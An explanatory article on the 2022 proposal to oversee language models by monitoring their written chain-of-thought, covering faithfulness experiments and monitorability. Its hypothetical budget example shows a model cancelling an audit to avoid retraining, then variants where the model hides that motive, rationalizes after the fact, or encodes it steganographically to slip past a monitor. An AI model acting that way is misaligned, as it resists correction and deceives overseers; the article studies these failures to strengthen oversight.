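# Externalized Reasoning Oversight: The 2022 Proposal to Supervise Language Models Through Their Written Reasoning

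## Written reasoning in language models by mid-2022

Externalized reasoning oversight, a proposal Tamera Lanham published in August 2022, would supervise AI language models through the reasoning they write down before they answer. A person or machine would read that reasoning and stop the model if it was planning something its developers would reject. The proposal drew on findings by several research groups, over roughly the previous nine months, that language models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps. It also drew on safety researchers' interest in why a model gives a particular answer, since a model with bad aims can still produce good-looking answers.

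### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in some text and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A paragraph of a hundred tokens takes a hundred such runs, called forward passes, and each pass sends the text through the same stack of layers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the largest version of Minerva, Google's mathematics model, has 118 layers. The model uses all 118 to choose each token, whether it is choosing the word "the" or the answer to a competition problem.

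A person can spend ten minutes on a hard sum, but a language model cannot take extra time before it produces a token. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested that this was part of why the large models of the time could write a working program and then fail to predict its output. They proposed changing the task rather than the model, so that the model could write any amount of text before its answer.

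In their example, 29 + 57, a model answering without steps must produce "8" as the first token of the answer, so it has to work out the carry from 9 + 7 within a single pass. With steps, it first writes that 9 + 7 makes 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 makes 8, and then the answer, 86. Each line takes one small operation, and the carried 1 is in the text, where the model can read it on the next pass. This hardly matters for two-digit numbers, but with ten digits the carries can form a long chain, and the model's fixed number of layers may be too few to work through it in a single pass.

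Inside the network, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, even when a later pass uses the internal results of an earlier pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the model can return a result from the late layers to the early ones for more work only by writing it as a token and reading it back in. They use this to argue that hard tasks force a model to reason in text that people can read.

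### From scratchpads to "Let's think step by step"

Nye and colleagues called the written working a *scratchpad*. They trained models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 100,000 addition problems with numbers of up to eight digits. Some models were trained only on problems and answers, while others were also trained on the schoolbook procedure in between, including the carries. Above a certain size, the models with scratchpads learned to add, while those without failed even at the largest size. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were longer than any in training, the models without scratchpads failed completely, while those with scratchpads improved with size.

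The gains on other tasks were more modest. Given four examples, a 137-billion-parameter model evaluated 20.1% of polynomials correctly with a scratchpad and 8.8% without. After training on only 374 programming tasks, a model that traced the code line by line predicted 5% of the outputs correctly, while a model that answered directly predicted 10%. With more training data, the scratchpad model did better than the direct one. Nye and colleagues also noted that they could see the model's errors by reading the scratchpads and revise the format accordingly.

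Most of these experiments involved training the model on written steps. In January 2022, a Google team got a model to write out its steps without such training. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, called chain-of-thought prompting. The team put eight worked examples before the question, each with its steps in ordinary English, and the model continued in the same style. In their best-known illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 after seeing examples that contain only questions and answers. When the examples include steps, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9.

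On GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. The gain depended heavily on model size. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM did slightly worse with written steps (4.1%) than without them (4.9%), and small models generally wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for gains at around 100 billion parameters, although the 62-billion-parameter PaLM improved from 9.6% to 29.9%.

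Wei and colleagues tested two explanations for why the steps help, and neither explained the gain on its own. The first was that more tokens mean more passes through the model, and so more computation. They had the model write a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation it needed, and it did about as well as with ordinary prompting. The second was that worked examples help the model recall relevant facts. In that case, writing the reasoning after the answer should also help, but it did not. These results are averages over whole benchmarks, so they show that sensible steps before the answer raise the score, but not whether the steps written for any one answer produced it. Wei and colleagues listed an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour among the method's attractions, but added in the same sentence that fully characterizing the computations behind an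 answer remained an open question.

In May 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues) showed that models could be prompted to reason without worked examples. The method adds "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model writes some reasoning. A program then feeds the question and the reasoning back in, followed by words such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model completes the sentence. This raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples still did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%, and the phrase brought no gain on commonsense questions. The two stages are attractive for oversight because a person or another program can read or change the reasoning before the model gives its answer.

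### Selection-inference

All these methods share a loophole. The model has the question in front of it the whole time, so it could settle on an answer first and write steps to match. A group at DeepMind tried to close the loophole by construction. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, divided every step of reasoning between two modules, each of them a language model with its own prompt:

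- The selection module receives the question and a list of facts, and picks out a few of the facts. It cannot make any up, because all it does is score the facts on the list, and the program takes the likeliest.
- The inference module receives the selected facts and nothing else. It never sees the question. It writes one new fact that follows from them.

The program adds the new fact to the list and starts again. After a fixed number of rounds, it takes the latest new fact as the answer. For example, the question might be what colour Greg is, and the list might contain the facts that Brian is a lion, that Brian is white and that Greg is a lion. In the first round, the selection module picks the two facts about Brian, and the inference module produces the new fact that lions are white. In the second round, the modules combine this with the fact that Greg is a lion to produce the answer that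 Greg is white.

Creswell and colleagues call such a trace *causal* because the model draws each inference from only the selected facts. That description fits the inference module. The selection module, however, also receives the question, and the trace does not show why it selects one fact over another.

On ten logic tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 58.75% with this method, 41.32% with chain-of-thought prompting and 2.94% with neither. The comparison with chain-of-thought prompting is more informative, because the 2.94% baseline makes the method look better than it is. The scoring required an exact match of wording, and the same model with neither method reached 57.31% when it only had to choose from a list of possible answers, although guessing also raises scores in that format. The method's bigger limitation is that someone must supply all the relevant facts in advance,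 which rules out most of what people ask a language model.

### Minerva

In the summer of 2022, Minerva impressed people by scoring 50.3% on the MATH benchmark, a result that Lanham's post cites. The best published score before Minerva was 6.9%. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) describes MATH as 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions such as the AMC 10 and the AIME, with difficulty levels from 1 to 5.

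Google had made Minerva by training PaLM further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. To get the 50.3% score, the model wrote 64 separate solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer was used. With a single solution per problem, it scored 33.6%. PaLM scored 8.8%, so much of the improvement that commentators tend to attribute to written reasoning came from the extra mathematical training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) later reported that a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, less than 1% of Minerva's size, scored 84.9% on MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from the same benchmark.

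Lewkowycz and colleagues graded Minerva's solutions only by their final answers, because they had no automatic way to check the steps. They also checked the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 problems by hand, and estimated that about 8% of its correct answers came with wrong or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% at the highest level of difficulty. Wei and colleagues had earlier found two such cases among 50 correct answers from LaMDA, another Google model, to the easier GSM8K problems. Creswell and colleagues wrote that chain-of-thought traces are often wrong even when the answer is right. These counts roughly support that claim for hard competition problems but not for school arithmetic, and the hard problems are closer to the kind of task on which oversight would matter.

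### Good outputs, unknown reasons

Most of this research aimed at higher scores, although Creswell and colleagues mention safety. Lanham connected it to the safety problem of a model that pursues goals its developers reject while all the output they see looks fine.

By 2022 a leading method for making language models behave was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's outputs, a second network learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the model towards outputs that this network scores highly. The raters can judge only what they see, so a model that gives a helpful answer because it has the aims its developers wanted earns the same reward as one that gives the same answer because looking helpful suits its purposes for now.

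Deception here means leading the overseer to a false belief because that belief serves the model's aims. Safety researchers expected it chiefly because some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, keeping one's current goals from being changed by retraining, and acquiring resources and power, help with almost any final goal. These are called convergent instrumental goals. A capable planner might adopt them whatever its developers had asked for, and it would then have a reason to hide them from people who could retrain it or switch it off. In 2022 the case for this rested far more on argument than on observed behaviour.

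The obvious remedy is interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a network's internal numbers what it is computing and why. It had made progress on small pieces of models but could not vet the plans of a large one. Even in 2025, Korbak and colleagues wrote that reliable, practical interpretability tools for overseeing AI agents would take further research breakthroughs. Written reasoning looked easier to use because anyone could read it, and developers already wanted the methods that produced it because they improved performance. However, nobody had shown that it accurately described what the model was doing.

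### The Visible Thoughts Project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, set out to obtain models with readable thoughts before chain-of-thought prompting existed. It announced the Visible Thoughts Project in November 2021. MIRI (2021) hypothesised that training language models "to produce visible thoughts" could make them more understandable. The training might also make them more capable, "though this is not the goal".

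The obstacle was a lack of training data. People seldom record the thinking behind each sentence they write, so a model trained on ordinary text has few examples to imitate. MIRI offered to pay writers for examples in a format taken from AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which a language model plays the dungeon master, who describes the world and decides what happens when the player acts. Each example would be a transcript of such a game, a few hundred to a thousand steps long, where a step is one full exchange between player and dungeon master.

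The author was to write out the dungeon master's thoughts alongside the story. In its instructions, MIRI asked that readers be able to follow the reasoning about which challenges to offer, how to interpret the player's input and work it into the story, and what should happen next. MIRI hoped that, from enough of these transcripts, a model like GPT-3 would learn to tell a story and explain how it came about, including which information and context had mattered at every step. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) announced $200,000 in prizes for the first part of the dataset and a further $1,000,000 for making it ten times larger.

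Even a perfect dataset would not have ensured that a model used the written thoughts to decide what happened next in the story. A human author writes both the thoughts and the story, so a model that imitates the author learns that certain thoughts and events appear together. If it can choose the next event without using the thoughts, they have no effect on the story, however sensible they sound.

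Other research soon reduced the need for the project's dataset. Two months after the announcement, Wei and colleagues got step-by-step text from off-the-shelf models with eight examples and no new dataset, though for short puzzles rather than stories of a thousand steps. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the project had closed and that the institute's leadership was pessimistic about humanity's ability to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

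## What the August 2022 proposal claimed

On 3 August 2022, Lanham published *Externalized Reasoning Oversight*, a short post about a research direction she had begun to explore. She was a machine learning engineer who had moved into AI safety. The research was her project at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. She planned to "use the reasoning itself as a channel for oversight".

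Lanham used "externalized reasoning" to mean any way of prompting a model so that it reads a question, writes some reasoning steps and then answers, including scratchpads, chain-of-thought prompting and selection-inference. She acknowledged that later methods might look different, and hoped the research would also apply to any that were similar enough.

### The argument

Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

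1. Models solve harder problems when they write out their reasoning, so developers already have a motive to use models that do.
2. Researchers can develop tests of whether a model's written reasoning is authentic, which means that an overseer can trust it not to conceal reasoning the overseer would reject.
3. Developers can create models that pass those tests.
4. An overseer can read the authentic reasoning and act on it, by blocking what the model was about to do or by retraining the model.
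5. Therefore, developers can detect and avoid models that reason their way to deception, power-seeking or anything else the developers disapprove of.

Lanham took the premise about performance from published results. She called the other three "conditions" and did not claim that any of them held. They are tasks for researchers, who would have to test the reasoning, create models whose reasoning is authentic, and oversee that reasoning. She claimed that productive work on all three could begin in 2022. An experiment showing that some model's written reasoning is misleading does not refute her, because the work may only be unfinished. She listed the possibility that one of the tasks is impossible among the ways the plan might fail, and a proof of that would refute her claim.

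The jobs depend on one another. Tests alone might show only that no existing model's reasoning can be trusted, and a developer who tries to create an authentic reasoner without tests cannot tell whether the attempt has worked. Lanham also thought that a design that makes concealed reasoning unlikely could make up for weaknesses in the tests. She had a few early ideas for such designs, including models with fewer layers. She wanted the resulting models to perform reasonably close to mainstream ones so that they could serve as a safe alternative.

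She proposed overseeing the model with automated tools that scan its reasoning as the model produces it, before anyone or anything acts on the answer. The tools could be simpler than the model they monitor, presumably because it is easier to recognise a written plan than to come up with it. She also considered using RLHF to train the model on human approval of its reasoning, but warned that this might teach the model to hide what it was doing.

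### One decision, with and without the reasoning

Suppose a company lets a language model manage its computing budget. Tonight's spending is $400 over the limit, and the model has to decide which of three jobs to cancel. A backup costs $100, a sales report that duplicates another team's work costs $500, and an audit of the model's past decisions costs $450. The audit might lead the company to retrain the model.

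The model writes that the backup is too cheap to help, and that cancelling either the report or the audit would save enough. It then writes that the audit could lead to retraining, that retraining could change its goals, and that it will therefore cancel the audit. It issues the command. Before the command reaches the company's servers, a second, smaller language model reads the reasoning, detects an attempt to avoid retraining, blocks the command and alerts a member of staff.

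On another night, the model might write that the sales report duplicates figures the company already has, and cancel it. The smaller model would find no problem, and the command would run.

An overseer who sees only the commands has much less evidence of a problem. Cancelling the audit saves $450, which covers the overspend, and a thrifty manager with no hidden motive might do the same. If the model cancelled audits month after month, someone might become suspicious, but the company would already have missed those audits. In this example, reading the reasoning lets the company catch the problem the first time.

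### What makes reasoning authentic

All of this depends on the model writing down its real reason. Lanham defined authenticity by its purpose, as "whatever is needed to trust that disapproved reasoning couldn't go undetected", and suggested some properties it might include.

CeSIA's *Process Oversight*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, cites Lanham's post and gives three such properties. The reasoning must be causally responsible for the conclusion, rather than merely justifying it afterwards. It must also be complete, with no critical step missing, and straightforward, which CeSIA explains as clear and free of hidden messages. In a comment on the post, Ought, a research organisation working on a similar approach, gave its own version as reasoning that is "legible, complete, and causally responsible for the conclusions".

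These three properties are all parts of authenticity, so checking for them is part of testing. They are distinct from Lanham's three conditions. A model could have all three properties and still be dangerous. In the example above, the model cancelled the audit, and the overseer caught it because its reasoning was authentic. Authentic reasoning can also be wrong. If the model had added up the savings incorrectly and acted on that total, its text would still have been an accurate record of how it reached its decision.

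A model can fall short on any one of the properties while satisfying the others, and in each case the company's audit fails without warning.

**Only causal responsibility fails.** The model decides to cancel the audit while it is still reading the question, because the audit might lead to retraining. It then writes that retraining is a risk but should not affect the decision, and that the audit can be cancelled because a similar one ran last month. The text mentions everything that mattered to the decision, and none of it is in code. But the model would have issued the same command without the written steps. The overseer reads that the model noticed a bad motive and rejected it, and allows the command.

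**Only completeness fails.** The model compares the costs in writing, and this comparison affects its answer. If someone changed the audit's written cost from $450 to $300, the model would cancel the sales report instead. With the real figures, it could cancel either one, and it cancels the audit to avoid retraining but doesn't write down that reason. The overseer sees correct arithmetic followed by a permissible choice. A test that only altered the written figures would show that they affect the answer, but it wouldn't reveal the unwritten reason.

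Reasoning can meet the other conditions and still contain steganography. Suppose training has taught a model to describe the money involved in a job as a "saving" instead of a "reduction" when the job threatens its goals, and the model later cancels any job marked with "saving". The text contains the information that decides the outcome, and swapping the two words would change the model's answer, but the overseer sees only an ordinary note about a budget.

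The model in this last case need not intend to deceive anyone. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, another early post, defines steganography as a system encoding information in its reasoning that humans cannot see. The definition explicitly does not require the system to deceive anyone or understand what the reader knows. A model could learn such a code simply because it helps produce better answers.

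The boundaries between the properties are not sharp. The steganography case treats a coded consideration as part of the written reasoning, but if completeness required every consideration to appear in plain language, a hidden message would make the reasoning incomplete. Ought's word "legible" also covers reasoning that hides nothing but is still unreadable, such as a private shorthand that only the model can follow. An overseer might notice the shorthand and refuse to approve the action, whereas a good hidden message looks like ordinary text.

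### Faithfulness and monitorability

Later researchers seldom use the word "authentic". Most papers measure *faithfulness*, and some measure *monitorability*. Neither is quite the property Lanham asked for in 2022, so results about them do not apply directly to her proposal.

Faithfulness is how well the written reasoning matches the process that produced the answer. Lanham adopted the term after joining the AI company Anthropic. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), a post she wrote with colleagues, introduces ways to measure faithfulness and reports that it varies with the task and the size of the model.

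Authenticity is less demanding than faithfulness in one respect and more demanding in another. If the budget model works out that 500 minus 400 is 100 without writing the sum down, its reasoning is slightly unfaithful. It could still be authentic by Lanham's definition, because the missing step hides nothing the overseer would reject. But a model whose reasoning is faithful 99 times out of 100 is not good enough if the exception happens on the night of the audit. Lanham wanted assurance that disapproved reasoning *couldn't* go undetected, and an average over many ordinary questions can't provide that, particularly if the model behaves differently when the stakes are high.

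Monitorability is how well a reader can detect or predict the behaviour of interest from the reasoning. It depends on the reader as well as the text, and the text need not be an accurate account of the whole process. Suppose the budget model gives a false reason for cancelling the audit, but also writes a reminder to delete the records of earlier audits. Its explanation is unfaithful, but the reminder would still let the overseer catch the model. There is some reason to expect such slips. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that language models often cannot keep information out of their reasoning even when instructed to.

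Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring but hold it to a lower standard than Lanham does. They write that it is "imperfect and allows some misbehavior to go unnoticed" and want developers to use it alongside other safety methods. An overseer that catches nine bad plans in ten could be well worth having by their standard, but it would not meet Lanham's. An experiment that finds unfaithful reasoning counts against authenticity only if the written reasoning omits something an overseer would have wanted to stop.

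### Why she expected more than from checking outputs

Lanham argued that overseeing a model's reasoning should give stronger guarantees of alignment than overseeing its outputs alone, because the overseer would gain insight into the process that caused the output. She considered the main advantage to be that developers could approve or disapprove of the actual reasoning.

The difference matters most for a model that behaves well only while someone is evaluating it. After the post appeared, Lanham told an interviewer that RLHF does not rule out such a model, and that developers can examine a model only on particular examples, without knowing how it will behave on unfamiliar ones. Checking outputs has the same limitation, since a thousand good answers are little evidence of how the model would answer in a situation where its aims favored a different response. A single transcript can expose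 the problem if the model writes that it is behaving well because someone is watching.

That advantage exists only if the reasoning is authentic. If it is not, written reasoning could leave the company worse off than no reasoning. An overseer might have questioned the command to cancel the audit if it had appeared alone, but might not after reading that the model had considered its own interest and set it aside.

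Lanham wanted to catch reasoning that involves convergent instrumental goals, including any deception that serves them. She also wanted to catch *non-myopic* reasoning, in which the model plans for effects beyond its current task. A model concerned only with its current answer has no reason to behave well today in order to gain influence next year. She gave these as examples and left open what else an overseer should reject.

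Lanham's proposal targeted only failures that depend on reasoning an overseer would disapprove of. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that an AI could cause a catastrophe as a side effect, without ever thinking about the people it harmed. Lanham replied that this kind of failure did not seem to depend on such reasoning, and so lay outside her target. She wrote that many other failure modes would remain even if the research were "wildly successful". Transparent reasoning might help with some of them, but that was not her main purpose.

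The proposal therefore addresses a model that has formed a plan its developers would reject, and it offers much less protection against one that has overlooked something important. This narrower target was still valuable, since a model with such a plan may also try to get around other safeguards.

### Why the work could start in 2022

Lanham described her proposal as "broadly actionable now", since models that reasoned in text were already in use. Many other AI safety proposals are hard to test because they concern systems that do not exist yet. She told the interviewer that she liked relying on something the field was doing by default, but that since writing the post she had become more worried that developers would move on to something else.

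The text is also easy to experiment on. Researchers have what Lanham called "read and write access" to it, so they can delete a step or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. To do the same with a model's internal numbers, they must first work out what the numbers represent. CeSIA calls interpretability "internalized reasoning oversight" and treats the two approaches as complementary.

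Different groups could also work on different parts at the same time. Someone could develop a scanner for power-seeking using the reasoning that models wrote in 2022, even though nobody yet knew whether that reasoning could be trusted. Ought said in its comment that it was already building tools for its own use. The tools recorded each small step of a task, such as finding out whether a medical study had used a placebo, so that a researcher could see where the reasoning had gone wrong.

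These are good reasons for doing the research, but they do not show that the finished scheme would work on a more capable model. Being able to edit a model's reasoning made the experiments easier to run in 2022, but the post could not establish whether the results would hold for later models.

### What she conceded

Lanham acknowledged that authenticity was "currently vaguely defined". Defining it by purpose does not give a procedure for deciding whether a particular transcript qualifies. She had drafted some tests, but they gave only qualitative evidence, and she judged even all of them together "far from foolproof". Researchers could use them to find suspicious cases but not to certify a model as safe.

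She put the tests in a separate document and made readers edit the link to open it, to stop automated programs from adding the document to the training data for language models. A model that had read the tests might anticipate them. One commenter suggested also including a *canary string*, a distinctive run of characters that developers can search for to find and remove a document from their training data.

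Designing better tests would require answering questions that Lanham had, in her words, "hardly even touched", including what it means for a model to be "actually using" its written reasoning and what makes a particular step "necessary". In the budget example, the model relied on its written comparison of the costs, but it might have reached the same decision without it. An experimenter who deletes the comparison and gets the same answer cannot immediately tell whether the model had ignored the comparison or had another way to reach that answer.

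She expected progress to resemble the nonprofit Alignment Research Center's work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it contains. In that work, one person proposes a solution, another looks for a case in which it fails, and they repeat the process with each improved version. She had done even less on creating authentic reasoners, and offered her ideas only to show that the task did not look impossible from the outset.

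A commenter challenged the weakest part of the plan, its first step. The commenter argued that showing in general that a model's text reflects its internal thinking would mean solving the central problem of interpretability, and perhaps eliciting latent knowledge as well. If so, this step was as hard as the problem Lanham was trying to avoid.

The objection is strong against a test that would have to work for every model and every task, but Lanham later argued for a less demanding approach. In a comment posted under her username and collected in *All of tamera's Comments + Replies*, she argued that nobody should trust a chain of thought blindly. Researchers should measure its faithfulness on the task in question and, if it is too low, not rely on reading the reasoning for that task. A company could then use the scheme for its budget decisions but not for other tasks. It would still need a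 measurement good enough to justify that choice, and a model that reasons honestly during the measurement might not do so afterwards.

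## Does the written reasoning cause the answer?

Lanham's scheme works only if the written reasoning causes the answer. She hoped to check this by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed.

A commenter on the 2022 post doubted that anyone could guarantee authentic reasoning. People also think in words, the commenter wrote, and even in private they often use those words to justify a decision they have already made for other reasons. The commenter asked what would stop a language model from doing the same. Researchers call it *post-hoc rationalization*, or post-hoc reasoning, when the written steps only defend a conclusion already reached.

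Lanham replied that tests should ideally detect any reasoning that did not cause the conclusion, and that two of her draft tests were a start. If the tests failed, she thought a design like selection-inference, which splits the reasoning between separate prompts, might still make long chains of motivated reasoning less likely. Another commenter suggested corrupting either the written steps or the model's internal representations of them, and researchers have since tried both.

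### Four ways to interfere with the reasoning

The first systematic test of Lanham's idea was *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which she published with Chen and other colleagues in July 2023. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant trained with RLHF and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, including school science (ARC and OpenBookQA), algebra word problems (AQuA) and logic questions from China's civil service exam (LogiQA). The model wrote 100 separate pieces of reasoning for each question, usually three to six sentences long. They then prompted it again for the single most likely answer.

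The team interfered with this reasoning in four ways:

- In *early answering*, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer straight away.
- In *adding mistakes*, a second model rewrote one sentence to include an error. The original model then wrote the rest of the reasoning from that point and answered.
- In *paraphrasing*, a second model reworded the first part of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there.
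- With *filler tokens*, they replaced all the reasoning with rows of dots.

One AQuA question says that 30% of a fictional people own a television, and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. After the team changed the 24% in the model's reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and picked 4.67%. The correct answer was slightly closer to 6%, so this choice is hard to explain unless the edited text influenced it.

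### The area over the curve

Lanham and colleagues summarised the early-answering results for each task in one number, the *area over the curve*. Suppose a model writes four sentences of reasoning per question. With none of the reasoning, 40% of its answers match those it gives with the full reasoning. The match rate rises to 50% after one sentence, 70% after two and 90% after three, and is 100% by definition after all four.

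These five points can be plotted on a graph, with the share of the reasoning on the horizontal axis and the share of matching answers on the vertical axis. Straight lines between the points form a curve, and the area under it splits into four strips, each 0.25 wide, with average heights of 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. That area is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.95) = 0.70. The whole graph has an area of 1, so the area over the curve is 0.30.

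Each length of reasoning gets its own score, and the task's score is their weighted average. If 60% of the samples had four sentences and scored 0.30, and the other 40% had five sentences and scored 0.40, the task would score 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.34.

A score of 0 means the model would have given the same answers without writing any reasoning. The score cannot reach 1 in practice, because even random guesses sometimes match the final answer. The team calculated the score for added mistakes in the same way, plotting the share of the reasoning that came before the mistake on the horizontal axis.

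The 175-billion-parameter model's results were:

| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
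| ARC (Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC (Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On AQuA, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On the three school science sets with the lowest rates, it did so less than 10% of the time. Part of this gap was unavoidable, since a model that gets 96% of the questions right with or without reasoning can change its answer on only a few of them.

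LogiQA has the second-highest scores, yet accuracy rose by only about one point, so the reasoning must have changed answers for the worse almost as often as for the better. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, the reasoning influenced some answers and lowered accuracy by nearly five points. Lanham's 2022 argument started from the fact that written reasoning improves performance, but these results show that the size of the improvement is a poor guide to how much the answers depend on that reasoning.

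### Extra computation and choice of words

The text could also affect the answer whatever its content, for example by giving the model more passes in which to compute. To test this, the team replaced the reasoning with rows of dots of many lengths, up to the length of the longest reasoning the model had written for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any task, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. Wei and colleagues had found much the same in 2022.

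However, neither team had trained its model to use dots. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which models trained to use dots maintained their performance when meaningless dots replaced their reasoning. The 2023 result therefore applies to ordinary models of that time, not to every model someone could train.

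The paraphrasing test checked whether the model was hiding information in its choice of words, in which case rewording the text should lower accuracy. Rewording made almost no difference on nearly all the tasks, however much of the text the team reworded. The team did not reword the last sentences because they almost always state the answer, which survives any rewording. They also withheld the question from the model that did the rewording, so that it could not improve the solution.

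This is good evidence that hidden wording did not produce the accuracy gains. It is much weaker evidence against occasional hidden messages, which an overseer would fear most, because a code that the model used once in a thousand answers would barely affect average accuracy.

Later models are more sensitive to wording. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. Of seven kinds of interference, paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently. The researchers attribute this to the loss of expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check". About 15% of the sentences in normal reasoning expressed doubt, but only 7% did after paraphrasing. The models then continued in the more confident style and caught fewer of their own mistakes.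 So a drop in accuracy after paraphrasing doesn't prove that the reasoning contained a hidden code.

### Larger models relied on the text less

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by how often each gave the same answer with and without its written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On six, it changed its answer more often than any other model they tried, including the smaller ones. The team suspected that the smaller models were not capable enough to use written reasoning, since they gained little or no accuracy from it.

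The team used addition problems to control difficulty directly, asking models to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each with two or three digits. Larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without written reasoning, and any given model was more likely to do so on easier sums. The written steps seem to have little effect on the answer when the task is easy enough for the particular model to solve without them.

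The team concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model, especially for easy tasks. This is a problem for the 2022 proposal, because Lanham wanted authentic reasoners to perform reasonably close to mainstream models. The finding is more encouraging for hard tasks, because even a large model may need to write out its steps to solve them.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appears to show the opposite effect of size, since larger models within a family scored as more faithful overall. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity as it answered with and without written reasoning. They separated this activity into features, which they treated as concepts, and deleted the features common to both runs. The further this lowered the probability of the answer, the more faithful they judged the reasoning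 to be.

But Wang and colleagues used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues count those cases as signs that the model does not rely on the text. The 2026 result suggests that larger models use the same concepts whether or not they write out their reasoning. The two findings are compatible, because this can be true even if the writing has no effect on the answer.

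### What an edit can miss

Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers. They could only rule out particular explanations, and they did not know whether they had thought of all of them. Interventions like theirs can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate how much the written reasoning affects the answer.

A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning misleads readers about how the model chose the answer. Suppose a model has to cancel one of two jobs. It lists the reasons for cancelling each, then cancels the job with the longer list, whatever the reasons are. Deleting a reason can change the decision, so the text passes the test for causal responsibility. But an overseer who reads the lists will wrongly think that the model weighed the reasons.

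The opposite mistake is to dismiss reasoning that the model used. Suppose a model works out 18 × 25 in two ways, first as 1,800 ÷ 4 and then as 500 − 50. Both give 450. If a researcher deletes either calculation, the model can use the other, so each looks unnecessary when tested alone. In an early-answering test, whichever calculation came first would appear to produce the answer, and the other would look post-hoc. The researcher would have to delete both to find out whether the model needed at least one of them. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten steps can be deleted in 1,023 ways.

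A model may also read an inserted mistake and correct it. Von Recum and colleagues interrupted models partway through problems in mathematics, science and logic, and inserted wrong steps, invented facts or irrelevant text. In nearly every case, the models still reached the correct answer in most of their attempts. After one false statement about multiplication, a model wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and went back to the problem.

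The models clearly processed the text, since expressions of doubt increased sharply just after the interference and the reasoning usually became longer. One 14-billion-parameter model wrote about 15% more after a false fact. Under the 2023 scoring, an unchanged answer like this would still count as evidence that the model ignores its reasoning. The models may have recovered so well partly because the researchers used only problems that every model had already solved.

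Removing a model's reasoning can also give a different result from substituting other reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested both on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using four tasks with two possible answers each. When the reasoning was replaced with dots, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When it was replaced with an argument for the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on one task, spotting anachronisms in statements about history. Written reasoning had raised accuracy on that task by only about one percentage point on average.

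The models did not need any reasoning to answer the anachronism questions, but they changed their answers when someone supplied bad reasoning. The same pattern may explain why adding mistakes produced higher scores than early answering on all eight of the 2023 tasks. Removing the reasoning is the more relevant test for oversight, because the overseer wants to know whether the model's own reasoning produced the answer. Substituting different reasoning shows only that the text can change the answer.

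### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

Since 2023 researchers have also looked for the answer inside the network while the model is still writing. They use a *probe*, a small program trained to predict something from a model's internal numbers. Cox and colleagues applied one just before the model wrote its first word of reasoning, and tried to predict which of the two answers it would give.

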